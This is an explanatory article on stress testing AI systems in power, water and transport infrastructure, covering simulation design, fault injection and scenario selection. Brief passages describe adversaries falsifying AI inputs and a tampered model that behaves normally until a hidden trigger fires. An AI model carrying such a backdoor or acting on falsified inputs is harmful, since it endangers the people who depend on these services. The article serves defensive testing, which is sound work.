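# Stress testing AI systems in critical infrastructure: disasters, cyberattacks and data disruption

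## What is a stress test of an AI system?

A stress test is a trial of a system under conditions deliberately worse than normal operation, to find where and how the system fails and whether it recovers. It is a way to look beforehand for failures like the one in December 2025, when Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the middle of San Francisco's streets during a power outage and held up traffic (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*). AI is spreading through critical infrastructure, meaning the power, water, transport and similar services that a society cannot do without for long. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, a planning note from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), expect these services to rely on AI increasingly, both in office computing and in the machinery that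 runs physical processes.

A stress test has five parts. Suppose a town's water utility lets an AI model decide when to run the pumps that fill the water tower. The *system tested* is the whole AI-enabled system, which includes the model, its sensors, software and operators, and the pumps and pipes it affects. The *stressor* is the disturbance. Here, the level sensor in the tower freezes and keeps reporting that the tower is three-quarters full. A *scenario* is a stressor with its timing, duration and surroundings specified, such as the sensor freezing for eight hours from four in the morning during a heat wave. The *simulator or test site* is a place where the disturbance can do no harm, such as a computer model of the town's pipes or an isolated rig of real pumps. The testers also do an otherwise identical baseline run there without the frozen sensor, for comparison. The *metric* is what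 they measure, perhaps the share of households with usable water pressure, hour by hour. The *pass mark* is the level the metric must reach. For instance, no district may go without water for more than thirty minutes.

The result depends on all of these choices. A controller that copes with a two-hour freeze may fail after eight hours, and an average over the whole town can look acceptable while one hillside district has no water. The pass mark is the easiest part to adjust after the test, which is a good reason to fix it early. In *A risk-based multi-level methodology to stress test critical infrastructure systems*, Esposito, Stojadinović and colleagues choose measures and acceptance criteria in step two of nine, before assessing any component. They also mark a result down when the analysis was cruder than the minimum required.

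### Origins of the method

*A scoping review and stress testing framework* (Cheshomi, Aydin and Comes, 2026) traces stress testing to medicine and materials science. A cardiologist puts a patient on a treadmill because some heart problems may not show at rest, and an engineer loads a steel sample until it breaks. Finance adopted the idea, and after the 2007 crisis it became routine to assess how a large bank would fare in a severe downturn. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, the European Council had the European Commission review the safety of every nuclear plant in the EU, which was in effect a stress test. Esposito and colleagues then adapted the method to other infrastructure facing natural hazards and applied it to an oil refinery, a port, an alpine dam, an oil pipeline, a gas field and an industrial district.

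People had little experience of stress testing software when they began applying the method to AI. Of the 72 infrastructure studies that Cheshomi and colleagues reviewed, 42 covered only physical equipment and just six included computers and networks. Sixty-six covered a single sector, most often water, although a power cut that stops the pumps is one of the more obvious ways a town can lose its water.

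The term "stress test" covers two kinds of test. A *risk stress test* estimates what could break and how likely that is. At the water utility, it would estimate how often a sensor fails during a heat wave and how many households would then lose their supply. A *resilience stress test* examines what keeps working and how the rest recovers. It can start with the sensor already out of action, whatever the cause, and follow the supply hour by hour until it is normal again. In *Resilience stress testing for critical infrastructure*, Linkov, Trump and colleagues (2022) argue that risk tests may be of limited use on their own, because they only identify the components that fail as the load varies, and propose combining the two kinds in tiers. A practical reason to keep risk tests is that a utility with a limited budget needs to know which failures are likely as well as which are survivable.

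### Robustness and resilience

Robustness is the ability to keep performing while a disturbance lasts. Resilience is the broader ability to prepare for, absorb, recover from and adapt to a disturbance. Suppose the utility tests two controllers with the frozen sensor. Controller A holds pressure at 95% of normal for six hours, after which the tower runs dry and engineers need two days to restore the supply. Controller B lets pressure fall to 70% within minutes, switches to a fixed pumping timetable, and returns to normal an hour after the sensor is working again. Controller A would do much better in a five-hour test, but Controller B would be the clear choice after a week-long test, which would include A's two-day loss of supply.

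*Modeling social resilience* (2023) likewise distinguishes resilience from robustness by recovery, and adds that infrastructure does not recover by itself. Someone has to replace a broken sensor, for example. A resilience test that excludes repair crews and operators therefore misses most of what it is meant to measure.

The usual definition comes from the US National Academies. The National Research Council's *Disaster Resilience* (2012) breaks resilience down into four abilities: preparing and planning for harmful events, absorbing them, recovering from them, and adapting to them with more success. Applied to the water tower, the four abilities look like this:

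- *Prepare*: before anything goes wrong, the utility fits a second sensor, writes the fixed timetable and drills its staff in using it.
- *Absorb*: while the false reading lasts, most homes still have water.
- *Recover*: the crew repairs the sensor, pressure returns to normal, and the operators hand control back to the model once they have checked what it is receiving.
- *Adapt*: the utility adds a check that rejects any reading that has not changed for an hour, and perhaps retrains the model on data from the event.

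A single simulated run can show absorption and recovery directly, but it shows preparation only through the effects of that preparation. To see adaptation, testers have to change the system and run the scenario again. This may be part of why few tests cover all four abilities. Of the 72 studies they reviewed, Cheshomi and colleagues classed 47 as resilience tests and 25 as risk tests. All 47 resilience tests examined absorption, but only three covered all four abilities. The reviewers suspect that absorption is easier to simulate, since preparation and adaptation involve institutions as well as equipment. The label "resilience test" is therefore weak evidence that a study measured recovery.

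Another useful consequence of the National Research Council's definition is that planning for one kind of disaster can help with a different kind, which the council calls an "all-hazards" approach. For example, the fixed timetable works whether a storm, a hacker or a dead battery disabled the sensor.

### Where AI sits in infrastructure

The effects of an AI failure depend on what the AI is used for. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, groups AI uses by layer, from sensors and valves at the bottom to business networks at the top. (Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment.) Models that learn to predict from data typically work in the lower layers, while large language models, which generate text, typically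 work in the business layers, sometimes on data exported from the lower ones.

Forecasting is the most indirect role. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes using machine learning to improve forecasts and to give control-room staff real-time recommendations. If a model underestimates demand for a freezing evening, too few power stations will be ready. Any harm comes hours later, and spare capacity may cover the shortfall.

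An anomaly detection model checks equipment data for signs of trouble. It can miss a fault, which then keeps getting worse, or raise a false alarm, which can shut down a healthy plant. CISA warns that false alarms also distract operators and so lead to further human error.

When AI gives advice, a person can stop its errors from affecting the equipment, but only if that person can tell good advice from bad. According to the same guidance, operators who rely on AI may miss problems that it fails to detect, and may lose the skill of running the plant by hand.

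When an AI system controls equipment directly, no person checks its commands before they take effect, and a wrong command can open a valve or a circuit breaker before an operator can read the screen. Some modern local controllers already run small pre-trained models for jobs such as balancing loads or holding equipment in a known safe state. Driverless cars are an example of direct control in a public place. A car that stops when in doubt protects its passengers but may block an ambulance.

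*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on governing AI in critical infrastructure, distinguishes errors of omission, in which a system does not act when it should, from errors of commission, in which it acts wrongly. A metric that counts only wrong actions would miss errors of omission, so a car that never moves would get a perfect score.

### Testing the model and testing the system

The usual way to test a model is to score its answers on past cases that were not in its training data, treating each case separately. In operation the cases are linked, because each decision the model makes affects its next input. If a model that controls the pumps filling a water tower runs them too little in one hour, the water level is lower in the next. A small error can build up over time, or the water stored in the tower can offset it. Scoring cases separately does not show which will happen, or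 whether a correct answer would arrive too late.

The two kinds of test can disagree because a mediocre model may be part of a system kept safe by an alert operator and a good fallback (whatever takes over when the AI cannot be relied on), while an excellent model may be part of a fragile system. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) gives two examples from the grid. If AI reroutes power after a fault, safety depends on whether its record of the network's layout and switch positions is correct. If AI schedules repair crews, it has to stay reliable when communications are failing. According to the review, researchers usually demonstrate such functions in simulations that assume the opposite of the conditions in real emergencies.

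The *Framework for AI Resilience through Evaluation of Systems and Technology* (2026), a Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC) project for the US defence department, starts from the period between a drop in an AI system's performance and a proper engineering fix. Its testable requirements include detecting the drop, identifying its cause, responding, retesting afterwards, and having operators ready. Most of these depend on how the model is monitored and managed, so an accuracy score would not measure them.

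### Disasters, attacks and lost data

Stressors fall into three types. A *disaster*, such as a storm, flood or earthquake, changes physical conditions, often to ones that are rare in the model's training data. In a *cyberattack*, an adversary changes what the system receives, stores or does, and chooses the timing and the target. In a *data disruption*, data are missing, late, frozen, corrupted or no longer representative. A software update or a worn-out sensor can cause this without any disaster or attack.

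One event can combine a disaster, a cyberattack and data disruption. For example, a hurricane could cross a region where AI helps to reroute electricity. Wind would bring down power lines, and mobile-phone masts would lose power, so half the meters would stop reporting. An intruder who had gained access months earlier could then send false switch positions when the operators were least able to check them. The AI would have to act on data about the grid that was partly out of date and partly false. The San Francisco outage combined stressors without an attacker. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) pointed out that it knocked out traffic signals and cellular networks together.

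Tests that apply one stressor at a time miss combinations in which one stressor removes the fallback for another. For example, a plan to telephone a crew when a meter stops reporting will fail if the telephones are also down. The existing literature focuses heavily on weather. Among the studies that Cheshomi and colleagues reviewed, 28 applied a climate-related stressor, such as a flood or drought, on its own, while only four used human-made stressors, including cyberattacks.

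### What AI adds to ordinary equipment failure

AI is prone to *grey failure*, in which the system still responds but its answers are wrong or degraded. This is harder to notice than a seized pump, which visibly stops. The controller with the frozen sensor, for example, issues commands on time, in the right format, and reasonable for a tower that is three-quarters full. A monitor that checks only whether the controller is running will report no fault. An attacker can cause something similar on purpose. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* describes how a tampered model may appear to work normally until a hidden trigger sets it off. The design goal is a system that makes its failures visible. ANSI (2026), the American standards institute, lists among NIST's examples AI that degrades gracefully under adverse conditions and alerts its human supervisors when it does.

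A second difference is that AI models depend on their training data. An engineer can often use physical laws to calculate how a pipe will behave at a pressure it has never been under. A model trained on past records is not guaranteed to be accurate in conditions those records don't cover. CISA warns that accuracy can decline as new data diverge from the training data, sometimes just because a plant has changed its process. A long record of good performance in ordinary conditions is therefore poor evidence of how a model will perform when a flood begins.

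Some AI systems also give different outputs for the same input. Engineers usually build randomness into large language models, so testing them takes more runs than testing a small predictive model inside a controller, which normally returns the same answer every time. If an AI adviser recommends something unsafe in one run out of twenty, a single run has a 95% chance of missing the fault, and twenty independent runs still have a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of missing it.

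Copies of a model also tend to fail together. A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several parts at once from one cause, and it can disable backups that seemed independent. It happens in ordinary machinery too, as when the tsunami at Fukushima disabled most of the plant's emergency generators. Software makes it easier to introduce this risk by accident, because every copy of a model has the same flaws. Suppose a controller fails in one storm out of a hundred, and a backup does too. If the failures are independent, both fail in one storm out of ten thousand. If the backup runs the same model on the same data, both fail in about one out of a hundred, so the backup adds almost nothing. Vehicles in a fleet can also block each other, which a test of a single car cannot reveal, however severe it is. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some of the stalled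 robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, and that clearing them might be difficult for an approach that treats each car as independent.

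## How is a simulated stress test built?

Researchers have not settled on a standard way to stress test AI in infrastructure. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) noted that no standard protocol existed for evaluating such assistants. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) observed that existing instruments set expectations for AI systems but do not, by themselves, specify how to audit those systems' robustness. The basic procedure is still simple enough to show with one small example.

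Suppose a regional grid has 14 substations and 20 power lines. An AI adviser reads the flow on every line. When a line nears its limit, the adviser recommends switching changes to reroute some of the power, and a human operator accepts or rejects them. The grid company wants to know what would happen if a storm brought down one line and, in the same minute, the sensor on a neighbouring line froze. The grid and all its results are hypothetical.

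### From the service to the retest

The company first states the service it wants to protect, the supply of electricity to its customers. Its main metric is therefore the number of simulated runs in which any customer loses power, and its pass mark is no more than two such runs in fifty. It also counts overload minutes, the time that lines spend above their rated limits, because an overload can show that a run came close to a blackout.

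The company starts with the service and works backwards to the ways it could be lost. Beling, McDermott and colleagues (2021) do this in *Developmental Test and Evaluation and Cyber Resilient Systems* with a hazard-analysis method called STPA. A *loss* is an unwanted outcome, here a blackout. A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to the loss, such as a line carrying more than its limit. An *unsafe control action* is a decision that leads to the hazard, such as the adviser recommending no change while the line overheats. A *loss scenario* explains why the adviser might do that, for example because of the frozen sensor. A stressor that the company cannot connect to any loss in this way is probably not worth simulating.

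The system boundary separates what the test simulates from what it assumes. The company puts the adviser, the sensors, the operator and the relays that automatically disconnect an overloaded line inside the boundary. It leaves the neighbouring region's grid outside and assumes that this grid keeps supplying a steady 40 megawatts. It has to write such assumptions down, because a storm big enough to bring down a line could also disturb the neighbouring grid. The operator is the hardest part to simulate. Replacing the operator with a rule that accepts every recommendation after two minutes makes the test easier to run, but it removes the one person who might have noticed the frozen reading. Beling and colleagues divide the work among three teams, so the engineers do not decide alone what to leave out. The system's owners set priorities, systems engineers build the models, and in-house adversaries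 look for weaknesses.

The company could use Grid2Op, an open-source power grid simulator for training and testing AI. At each step, the grid is in a true state *s*, which includes the real flows and switch positions. The adviser receives an observation *o* of that state and chooses an action *a*. The simulator then calculates the next state from *s* and *a*, with some randomness, and the process repeats. Mussi, Losapio and colleagues (2024), in *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility*, call this a Markov decision process, or a "partially observable" one when *o* reveals only part of *s*. In a Grid2Op competition that Marot (2022) describes, each test scenario covered a week in 2,016 five-minute steps, so an early mistake had plenty of time to grow. Five-minute steps are too long to show a voltage swing that lasts a second, so a company worried about such swings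 would need a different simulator.

Before adding any disruptions, the company makes baseline runs of a windy six-hour evening. If customers lose power in these runs, either the grid is already too weak or the simulator is wrong, and the company would later wrongly blame the storm. It also helps to run the evening without the AI adviser, using only the operator's standing rules, because otherwise the company may learn how the grid copes with a storm but not whether the AI helps.

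The company then injects the stressor at the evening peak, when the lines have the least spare capacity. It simulates the evening four times: with no fault, with only the line down, with only the sensor frozen, and with both.

Each version needs many runs, because wind and demand vary and a single run may avoid an outage by luck. A *random seed* is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and the same seed reproduces the same wind and demand. Running each of the four versions with 50 seeds gives 200 runs. Suppose customers lose power in none of the baseline runs, one of the runs with the line down, none of the runs with the sensor frozen, and 18 of the runs with both faults. The frozen sensor does no harm by itself, because its reading stays roughly right while the flows are normal. Once the line comes down, its power shifts to the neighbouring line, and the adviser still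 receives a normal reading from the frozen sensor while that line overheats.

Using the same seeds throughout also lets the company compare runs in pairs. Let *S* be the overload minutes in a stressed run and *B* the overload minutes in the baseline run with the same seed. The variance of the difference between them is:

Var(*S* − *B*) = Var(*S*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*S*, *B*)

Suppose *S* and *B* each have a standard deviation of ten minutes. If the company compared unrelated evenings, the covariance would be zero and the variance of the difference would be 200. With shared seeds, an evening of high demand is bad in both runs. If their correlation is 0.9, the variance falls to 100 + 100 − 180 = 20. The company can then estimate the storm's average effect as precisely with fifty pairs as with 500 unpaired runs of each kind.

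Pairing can fail without anyone noticing. If the adviser's response to the storm makes the program draw one extra random number, every later value for wind and demand changes, and the two runs no longer simulate the same evening. Programmers prevent this by giving wind, demand and equipment faults separate streams of random numbers. If setting a seed doesn't make the adviser's responses repeatable, testers need to run each evening several times.

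The grid has failed, with 18 blackouts in 50 runs, so the company looks for a fix. The power flowing into a substation must equal the power flowing out plus what local customers use, apart from small losses. If a reading is frozen when the line goes down, the readings no longer balance. The company adds a check for this mismatch. When the check finds one, the adviser stops giving advice and the operator switches to a prepared plan.

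The retest starts with the same 50 seeds, to see whether the fix works on the original evenings. It should also repeat the baseline runs, because a check that is too sensitive would block the AI's advice on days without a fault. It then needs new seeds and frozen sensors in other places. If blackouts fall to one in 50 on the original evenings but remain at seven in 50 when a different sensor freezes, the company has fixed the problem for only one sensor. Marot's competition guarded against this kind of over-fitting by using separate scenarios for validation and for the final test, and the ranking of the teams was stable across the two. In one track, contestants trained on five versions of the energy mix, scaled from 1 to 3 times, and were tested on four others. Three of those lay between values used in training, and only the fourth, at 3.2 times, was outside the training range.

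### Where to inject the stressor

The loop from state to observation to action has four places where a stressor can enter:

- *The physical environment*: a line falls or demand jumps. The true state *s* changes, and healthy sensors report the change.
- *The data the AI sees*: a sensor freezes or an intruder sends false readings. The observation *o* changes while *s* stays the same.
- *The commands the AI sends*: the action *a* arrives late, in altered form or not at all. For example, the operator accepts a recommendation to open a switch, and the switch does not move.
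- *The computing the AI runs on*: the step from *o* to *a* goes wrong. An overloaded server may deliver advice ten minutes late, or an intruder may replace the model itself.

False data can look the same as real damage to the adviser, but the grid behaves differently. If a line really falls, its power takes other routes, the remaining sensors show the consequences, and relays may disconnect more equipment whatever the adviser does. If the line has fallen only in the adviser's data, the grid stays healthy until somebody acts on bad advice. The right response may be to reroute power at once after a real fault, but to leave the grid alone after a false one. A test with false data also makes the cause of any harm easy to identify, because nothing else in the simulated grid has changed.

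Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, use this kind of test on AI that relieves overloaded power lines. They add programs called perturbation agents to the Grid2Op simulator. These programs alter the AI's inputs but not the grid itself. The opponent in Marot's competition targeted the physical grid and could attack any of ten power lines. A robustness score from one test is therefore poor evidence of how an AI would perform on the other, even though both use the same simulator.

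When testers falsify data, the scoring program must still read the simulator's true state. If it reads the same frozen sensor as the adviser, the overload never appears in the results and a failed run looks like a pass.

Testers may also lack the access they need. Beling and colleagues point out that testers can do many standard tests by changing a system's surroundings, while resilience tests require them to change its internal states. A grid company that buys its adviser from a supplier may be able to feed it false readings but not to delay its calculations, so it would be sensible to agree on test access in the contract.

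Artificial stressors save a good deal of money and time. In *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, a guide to a tool from the software company Kitware, RichardWebster and Veenhuis (2026) alter images to imitate real-world conditions and vary the severity in controlled steps. They still call field data the "gold standard" and recommend artificial changes as a complement to it, partly to find where a model is most fragile.

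### From software to live equipment

Grid2Op is software throughout. Other kinds of test include more of the real world, at a price.

| Method | Realism | Cost | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | Includes only what its builders put in | Low, with thousands of runs possible | None to the service |
| Linked simulators | Shows failures that spread from one system to another | Moderate, and harder to repeat exactly | None to the service |
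| Digital twin | Follows one particular system, using that system's data | High, with regular updating | Low, if it cannot send commands to the real system |
| Hardware in the loop | Includes real devices, such as relays | High, and no faster than real time | Damage to laboratory equipment |
| Live fault injection | Uses the real system and its staff | Little extra equipment, but close supervision | Customers can lose the service |

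*Linked simulators* are separate models that exchange data as they run. The grid company could connect its grid model to a model of the telephone network that carries the sensor readings. It might then find that the fallen line also powered a telephone mast, which would explain why a line and a sensor could fail in the same minute. Timing is difficult because messages travel in milliseconds while the grid model moves in steps of minutes, and the results can depend on how often the two models exchange data. *Enhanced Validation Methods and Benchmark* (Kamsamrong, Widl and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on reproducibility and uncertainty in tests of energy systems that combine computing with physical equipment.

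A *digital twin* is a model of one particular system that uses data from that system. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) describes a twin of UK airspace for training and testing AI that does the work of air traffic controllers. The twin can simulate one sector for a given day while replaying recorded traffic in the rest of the airspace. This gives the AI realistic traffic to handle. But the replayed aircraft follow their recorded paths whatever the AI does, so this kind of test cannot show how a bad decision in one sector would disrupt traffic in the next.

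The twin can also run faster than real time. According to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), testers can vary the density of traffic, the weather and the geometry of conflicts between aircraft, and the software scores the AI automatically. Because these scores do not fully capture whether a decision was appropriate, human controllers can also inspect the AI's plans, take over individual aircraft and comment on its decisions. This human review takes a lot of time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), assessors tested two AI agents in three 30-minute runs each, and a separate assessor moderated the results. Three runs can show that an agent works clumsily, but they are far too few to estimate how often it makes a serious mistake.

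In a *hardware-in-the-loop* test, a real device exchanges signals with a simulator and behaves as if it were connected to the real system. The grid company could connect one of its relays to a simulator and check whether it disconnects the overheating line when the software model predicts it will. Because the relay runs in real time, the 200 six-hour evenings in the example would take 50 days of continuous running, so the company would probably test only a few of the worst.

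*Live fault injection* means causing faults in a system while it is in service. Software companies call it *chaos engineering*. Netflix popularised it with Chaos Monkey, which shut down the company's own servers at random to check that viewers would not notice. Engineers predict what will happen, limit how many customers the fault can reach, and stop the test if the effects exceed that limit. The method suits services with many interchangeable servers. A power grid has few spare lines, so its operators would not cut one on a winter evening to test an AI adviser. The grid company could instead run a second copy of the adviser on live data, keep its advice off the operator's screen, and cut only that copy's sensor feed. Even simulated tests need isolation from live systems, since misconfigured cyber evaluations reached real organisations in 2026.

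### Checking the simulator against recorded events

To check a simulator, engineers replay an event whose outcome they know. The grid company might choose a night when a line failed. It sets the simulator to the demand, generation and switch positions recorded just before the failure, removes the same line, and compares the simulated flows with the measured ones. It should decide beforehand how much error is acceptable. It should also choose an event that nobody used to tune the simulator, because a good match on a tuning event shows only that the tuning worked.

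For the air traffic tests, the researchers used recordings of three exercises by trainee controllers at a training college and reproduced the aircraft's paths in the digital twin. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* reports average horizontal errors of 0.17 to 0.26 nautical miles (roughly 310 to 480 metres) and average vertical errors of 10 to 37 feet. These errors are small compared with the usual separation between aircraft in en route airspace, which is five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. The share of aircraft within the researchers' error threshold was 100% in the first exercise, 97.9% in the second and 92.1% in the third. The third exercise nevertheless had the smallest average horizontal error, so using only that measure would have wrongly ranked it as the most accurate.

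Because the trainees' exercises were also simulations, the comparison shows that one simulator can closely reproduce another. This is useful for giving an AI agent the same exam as a trainee, but it is weaker evidence about real aircraft. A match on ordinary events also does not establish that a simulator would be accurate in a catastrophe that nobody has recorded.

Even an accurate simulator can give a misleading test if its connection to the AI is poor. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* divides the case for trusting the airspace twin into separate claims, each needing its own evidence. One claim is that radar data, coordination messages and the AI's commands pass between the twin and the AI completely and correctly. Engineers have to check both the content and the timing of these exchanges under a realistic load. If radar data reached the AI twenty seconds late, the delay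 would be an unplanned stressor and would lower the AI's score.

Outsiders often cannot check a simulation against past failures, because grid companies hold those records and frequently keep them confidential. For this reason, *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* recommends building synthetic but realistic environments. Anyone can repeat a test in such an environment, but only a company with real records can establish how closely the synthetic grid resembles an actual one.

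### Starting with cheap tests

Few companies have the resources to run every possible fault through a detailed simulator. The tiered approach that Linkov and colleagues propose starts with basic screening and ends with detailed models. The grid company could begin with a meeting at which operators go through the 20 line sensors and ask what the adviser would do if each one froze. It could then use a simple flow model to test the handful of failures that seem dangerous, and save linked simulators, real relays and human operators for the two or three worst cases.

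With this approach, a crude early tier can discard the scenario that matters most. In the example, the frozen sensor caused no blackouts by itself, so a company that screened faults one at a time would have discarded it. The first tier has to keep some combinations even if neither fault looks serious alone. Sending a few randomly chosen "harmless" scenarios to the detailed models would also help check the screening.

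### Three testing programmes

Institutions in the United States and Europe are trying to turn these steps into procedures that others can reuse. The American defence programme FAIREST grew out of an earlier framework for cyber resilience called FOREST, which Beling and colleagues developed. FOREST assumes that an attack will succeed and tests what happens next. One of its examples is a vehicle that compares the outputs of two GPS units to detect tampering and switches to inertial navigation, which works out position from the vehicle's own movements, if they disagree. The framework divides the response to an attack into seven elements:

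1. *sensing* that something is wrong
2. *isolation* of the cause
3. *options* for responding
4. *evaluation* of those options
5. the operator's *confidence* in them
6. the *readiness* of the chosen fallback
7. its *execution*

Each element has its own metrics. For sensing, Beling and colleagues divide the number of faults the system detected by the number the testers injected, so a system that detected 40 of 50 faults would score 0.8. Beling and Standard (2022), in *Measurable Requirements for Operational Resilience*, caution that such requirements measure components, not resilience itself. In the GPS example, for instance, two identical receivers might detect every fault that affects only one of them but still agree with each other when the same false signal reaches both.

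SERC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Resilience Through Evaluation of Systems and Technology* (FAIREST, 2025) adapts this method to AI. It sets out nine elements in three phases: resilience planning, resilient response, and human-AI teaming. Retesting is the testable requirement that most clearly adds to FOREST's seven elements. It makes sense for AI because retraining a model to fix one fault can introduce another.

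The researchers demonstrated FAIREST in a simulation in which several agents crossed a minefield while visibility fell. Agents using the FAIREST strategy encountered fewer mines than those relying on the degraded model, according to SERC, whose summary gives no figures. A degraded model is also easy to outperform, so a comparison with a simple fallback, such as slowing down or stopping, would be more informative. So far, the framework is a method for planning tests, and its developers leave setting threshold values and modelling cyberattacks to future research.

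The EU's AI4REALNET project tests AI for civilian infrastructure in simulators. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027, and its partners include the grid operators RTE and TenneT, according to Bessa in *AINETUS*. Researchers use Grid2Op for power grids, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic, and in each simulator perturbation agents imitate cyberattacks and failures, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. They measure performance during a perturbation, recovery after it, and the workload and trust of the people working with the AI. The evaluation protocol has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* divides the evaluation into two validation campaigns.

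A shared protocol makes it possible to compare AI systems on the same terms, which was hard when every laboratory designed its own test. With 62 indicators, almost any system will do well on some, so anyone using the protocol to approve a system would need to decide beforehand which indicators count most. The twelve scenarios average four per sector, which is a small sample of what can go wrong on a railway.

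The US Department of Energy's Mjölnir testbed, announced in April 2026 with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, focuses on attacks. Utilities, suppliers and researchers upload an AI model and run adversarial tests on it. Edwards (2026) reports in *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed* that the testbed estimates how likely the model is to behave unsafely, reveal sensitive data or perform worse after a failure or intrusion. The department also promises "apples-to-apples comparisons" that show which models are most robust and by what margin, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. Neither report includes results for any model.

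Such comparisons could help a utility choose between two suppliers, particularly if it has no security researchers of its own. But the utility would still have to test the whole system on its own grid, because an uploaded model is tested without the sensors, relays and operators it will work with.

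## How are the scenarios chosen?

A system can pass every stress test because nobody tried the scenario that breaks it. Testers can choose scenarios in several ways, and each tends to miss different failures. Applying all the methods to the same system makes these differences easiest to see.

Suppose an island's grid company uses an AI dispatcher, a model that sets each generator's output every fifteen minutes. The dispatcher forecasts demand from the time of day and the outdoor temperature. It schedules enough generation to meet the forecast and keeps another 20 megawatts (MW) in reserve, equal to the output of the island's largest generator.

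### Past events

The company could replay the worst storm in its records. Such a storm is clearly possible because it has already happened, and the records include details that are hard to invent, such as the order in which the lines failed. Testers can also build scenarios from many events. *Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks* (2026) uses outage records from 2015 to 2023 to construct four weather scenarios for a simulated grid with 118 nodes and the communication network connected to it. The scenarios reflect event type, location, severity and how the number of affected customers ranks against other events.

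Nine years is a short record for rare events. A storm with a 1% chance of occurring in any year has only about a 9% chance (1 − 0.99⁹) of appearing in it.

Replays also need extra care when the system contains AI. If the dispatcher's training data included the storm, the replay partly tests its memory, so the company should keep a few severe events out of that data. People had scheduled the generators before the original storm, and the AI might have had different ones running when the first line fell, so it should run the simulated grid for a day or so before the storm arrives.

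### Standard contingencies

Power engineers routinely check that a grid can survive the loss of any one of its N components, which they call the N-1 criterion. An N-2 test does the same for every pair. These tests cover every combination of the chosen size, and nobody has to estimate how likely each loss is. The island's dispatcher passes N-1 for generators because its reserve can replace the largest one.

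The list grows quickly when testers move beyond single losses. A system with 30 components has 30 possible single losses, 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. A system with 5,000 components has about 12.5 million pairs. Treating all pairs alike is also wasteful, because two cables in the same trench are much more likely to fail together than two at opposite ends of the island.

A traditional N-1 list covers lines and generators but no AI, so the company would have to add the AI dispatcher, its server and each of its data feeds. It should also test what happens when each of these gives wrong output, since N-1 usually means that a component has stopped. A temperature feed stuck at 8°C might not set off an alarm, as a dead one probably would.

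### Expert worst cases and known attacks

Experts can propose events that have never happened, but they tend to propose familiar kinds of event. *Embracing the jellifish* describes a meeting in Hamburg about rare disasters, where the author asked the group to guess what single cause could make power plants as far apart as Israel, Scotland and Sweden fail. People suggested cyberattacks, extreme weather and faulty equipment. Jellyfish have in fact clogged the cooling-water intakes of power plants in all three places.

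Even when somebody thinks of an unusual event, it may fall below the probability threshold of a traditional risk assessment, according to *Definitions and taxonomy for high impact low probability*. Cheshomi and colleagues recommend involving frontline operators and community representatives, who may know things that analysts do not. A maintenance worker on the island, for example, might know that the weather station loses power whenever a certain substation floods. Only 13 of the 28 studies in their review that set out a framework or workflow for stress testing explicitly involved stakeholders.

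For deliberate attacks, testers can copy methods that real attackers have used. *Multidimensional Resilience for Electrical Power Systems* (2026) bases its scenarios on the coordinated cyberattack on Poland's energy infrastructure on 29 December 2025. It simulates three increasingly severe attacks on a standard 39-node model of the New England grid. In the mildest, the attacker changes the output setting of one 190 MW solar plant close to the areas of highest demand. The next combines several methods of attack, and the most severe assumes a state-sponsored attacker with unlimited resources. The study also raises demand by 25% to reflect the Polish winter.

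Unlike a single worst case, an escalating series like this can show how severe an attack a grid can withstand. Almost any system would fail against an attacker with unlimited resources, so testing that case may not help a company choose between two designs. Copying a past attack also has a particular weakness when the system being tested is an AI. An attacker who had studied the island's dispatcher might falsify its temperature readings, and a test modelled on an attack against a solar plant would not reveal this vulnerability.

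### Working back from an unacceptable outcome

*Reverse stress testing* starts with an outcome the company could not accept and works back to the conditions that would produce it. Banks use it to find out what would make them fail. A hazard analysis such as STPA also works backwards from a loss, but a reverse stress test quantifies the conditions.

Suppose the island company decides that a shortfall of more than 5 MW for half an hour is unacceptable, because it would have to cut off the water-treatment works. A backup power station could cover the shortfall, but it takes an hour to start. Let *G* be the generation lost and *F* the amount by which real demand exceeds the dispatcher's forecast, both in megawatts. After using its reserve of 20 MW, the island has an unacceptable shortfall if:

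*G* + *F* − 20 > 5

*G* and *F* must therefore add up to more than 25 MW. Losing the largest generator accounts for 20 MW, so a forecast error of just over 5 MW would be enough to bring the total above 25 MW. If demand rises by 1.5 MW for every degree the temperature falls, a temperature reading 3.4 degrees too high would cause the dispatcher to make an error of that size.

That is a small error for a winter evening. If the temperature usually falls by five degrees between four and eight o'clock, a feed that freezes at four will make the forecast 7.5 MW too low by eight. If the largest generator then fails, the island will be 7.5 MW short. Neither fault alone would cause a shortfall, so an N-1 test would miss the problem.

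The company next looks for something that could cause both faults. It may find that the weather station and the generator's control equipment draw power from the same substation, or that severe cold can disable both. *Threat-agnostic resilience* (Trump, Mitoulis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the 2021 Texas power crisis, when extreme cold affected both the gas supply and electricity generation, each of which depended on the other.

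Finally, the company simulates the whole evening. The calculation assumes that the dispatcher never reacts to its own error, but a good dispatcher might detect from the meters that demand was above the forecast and start the backup station early.

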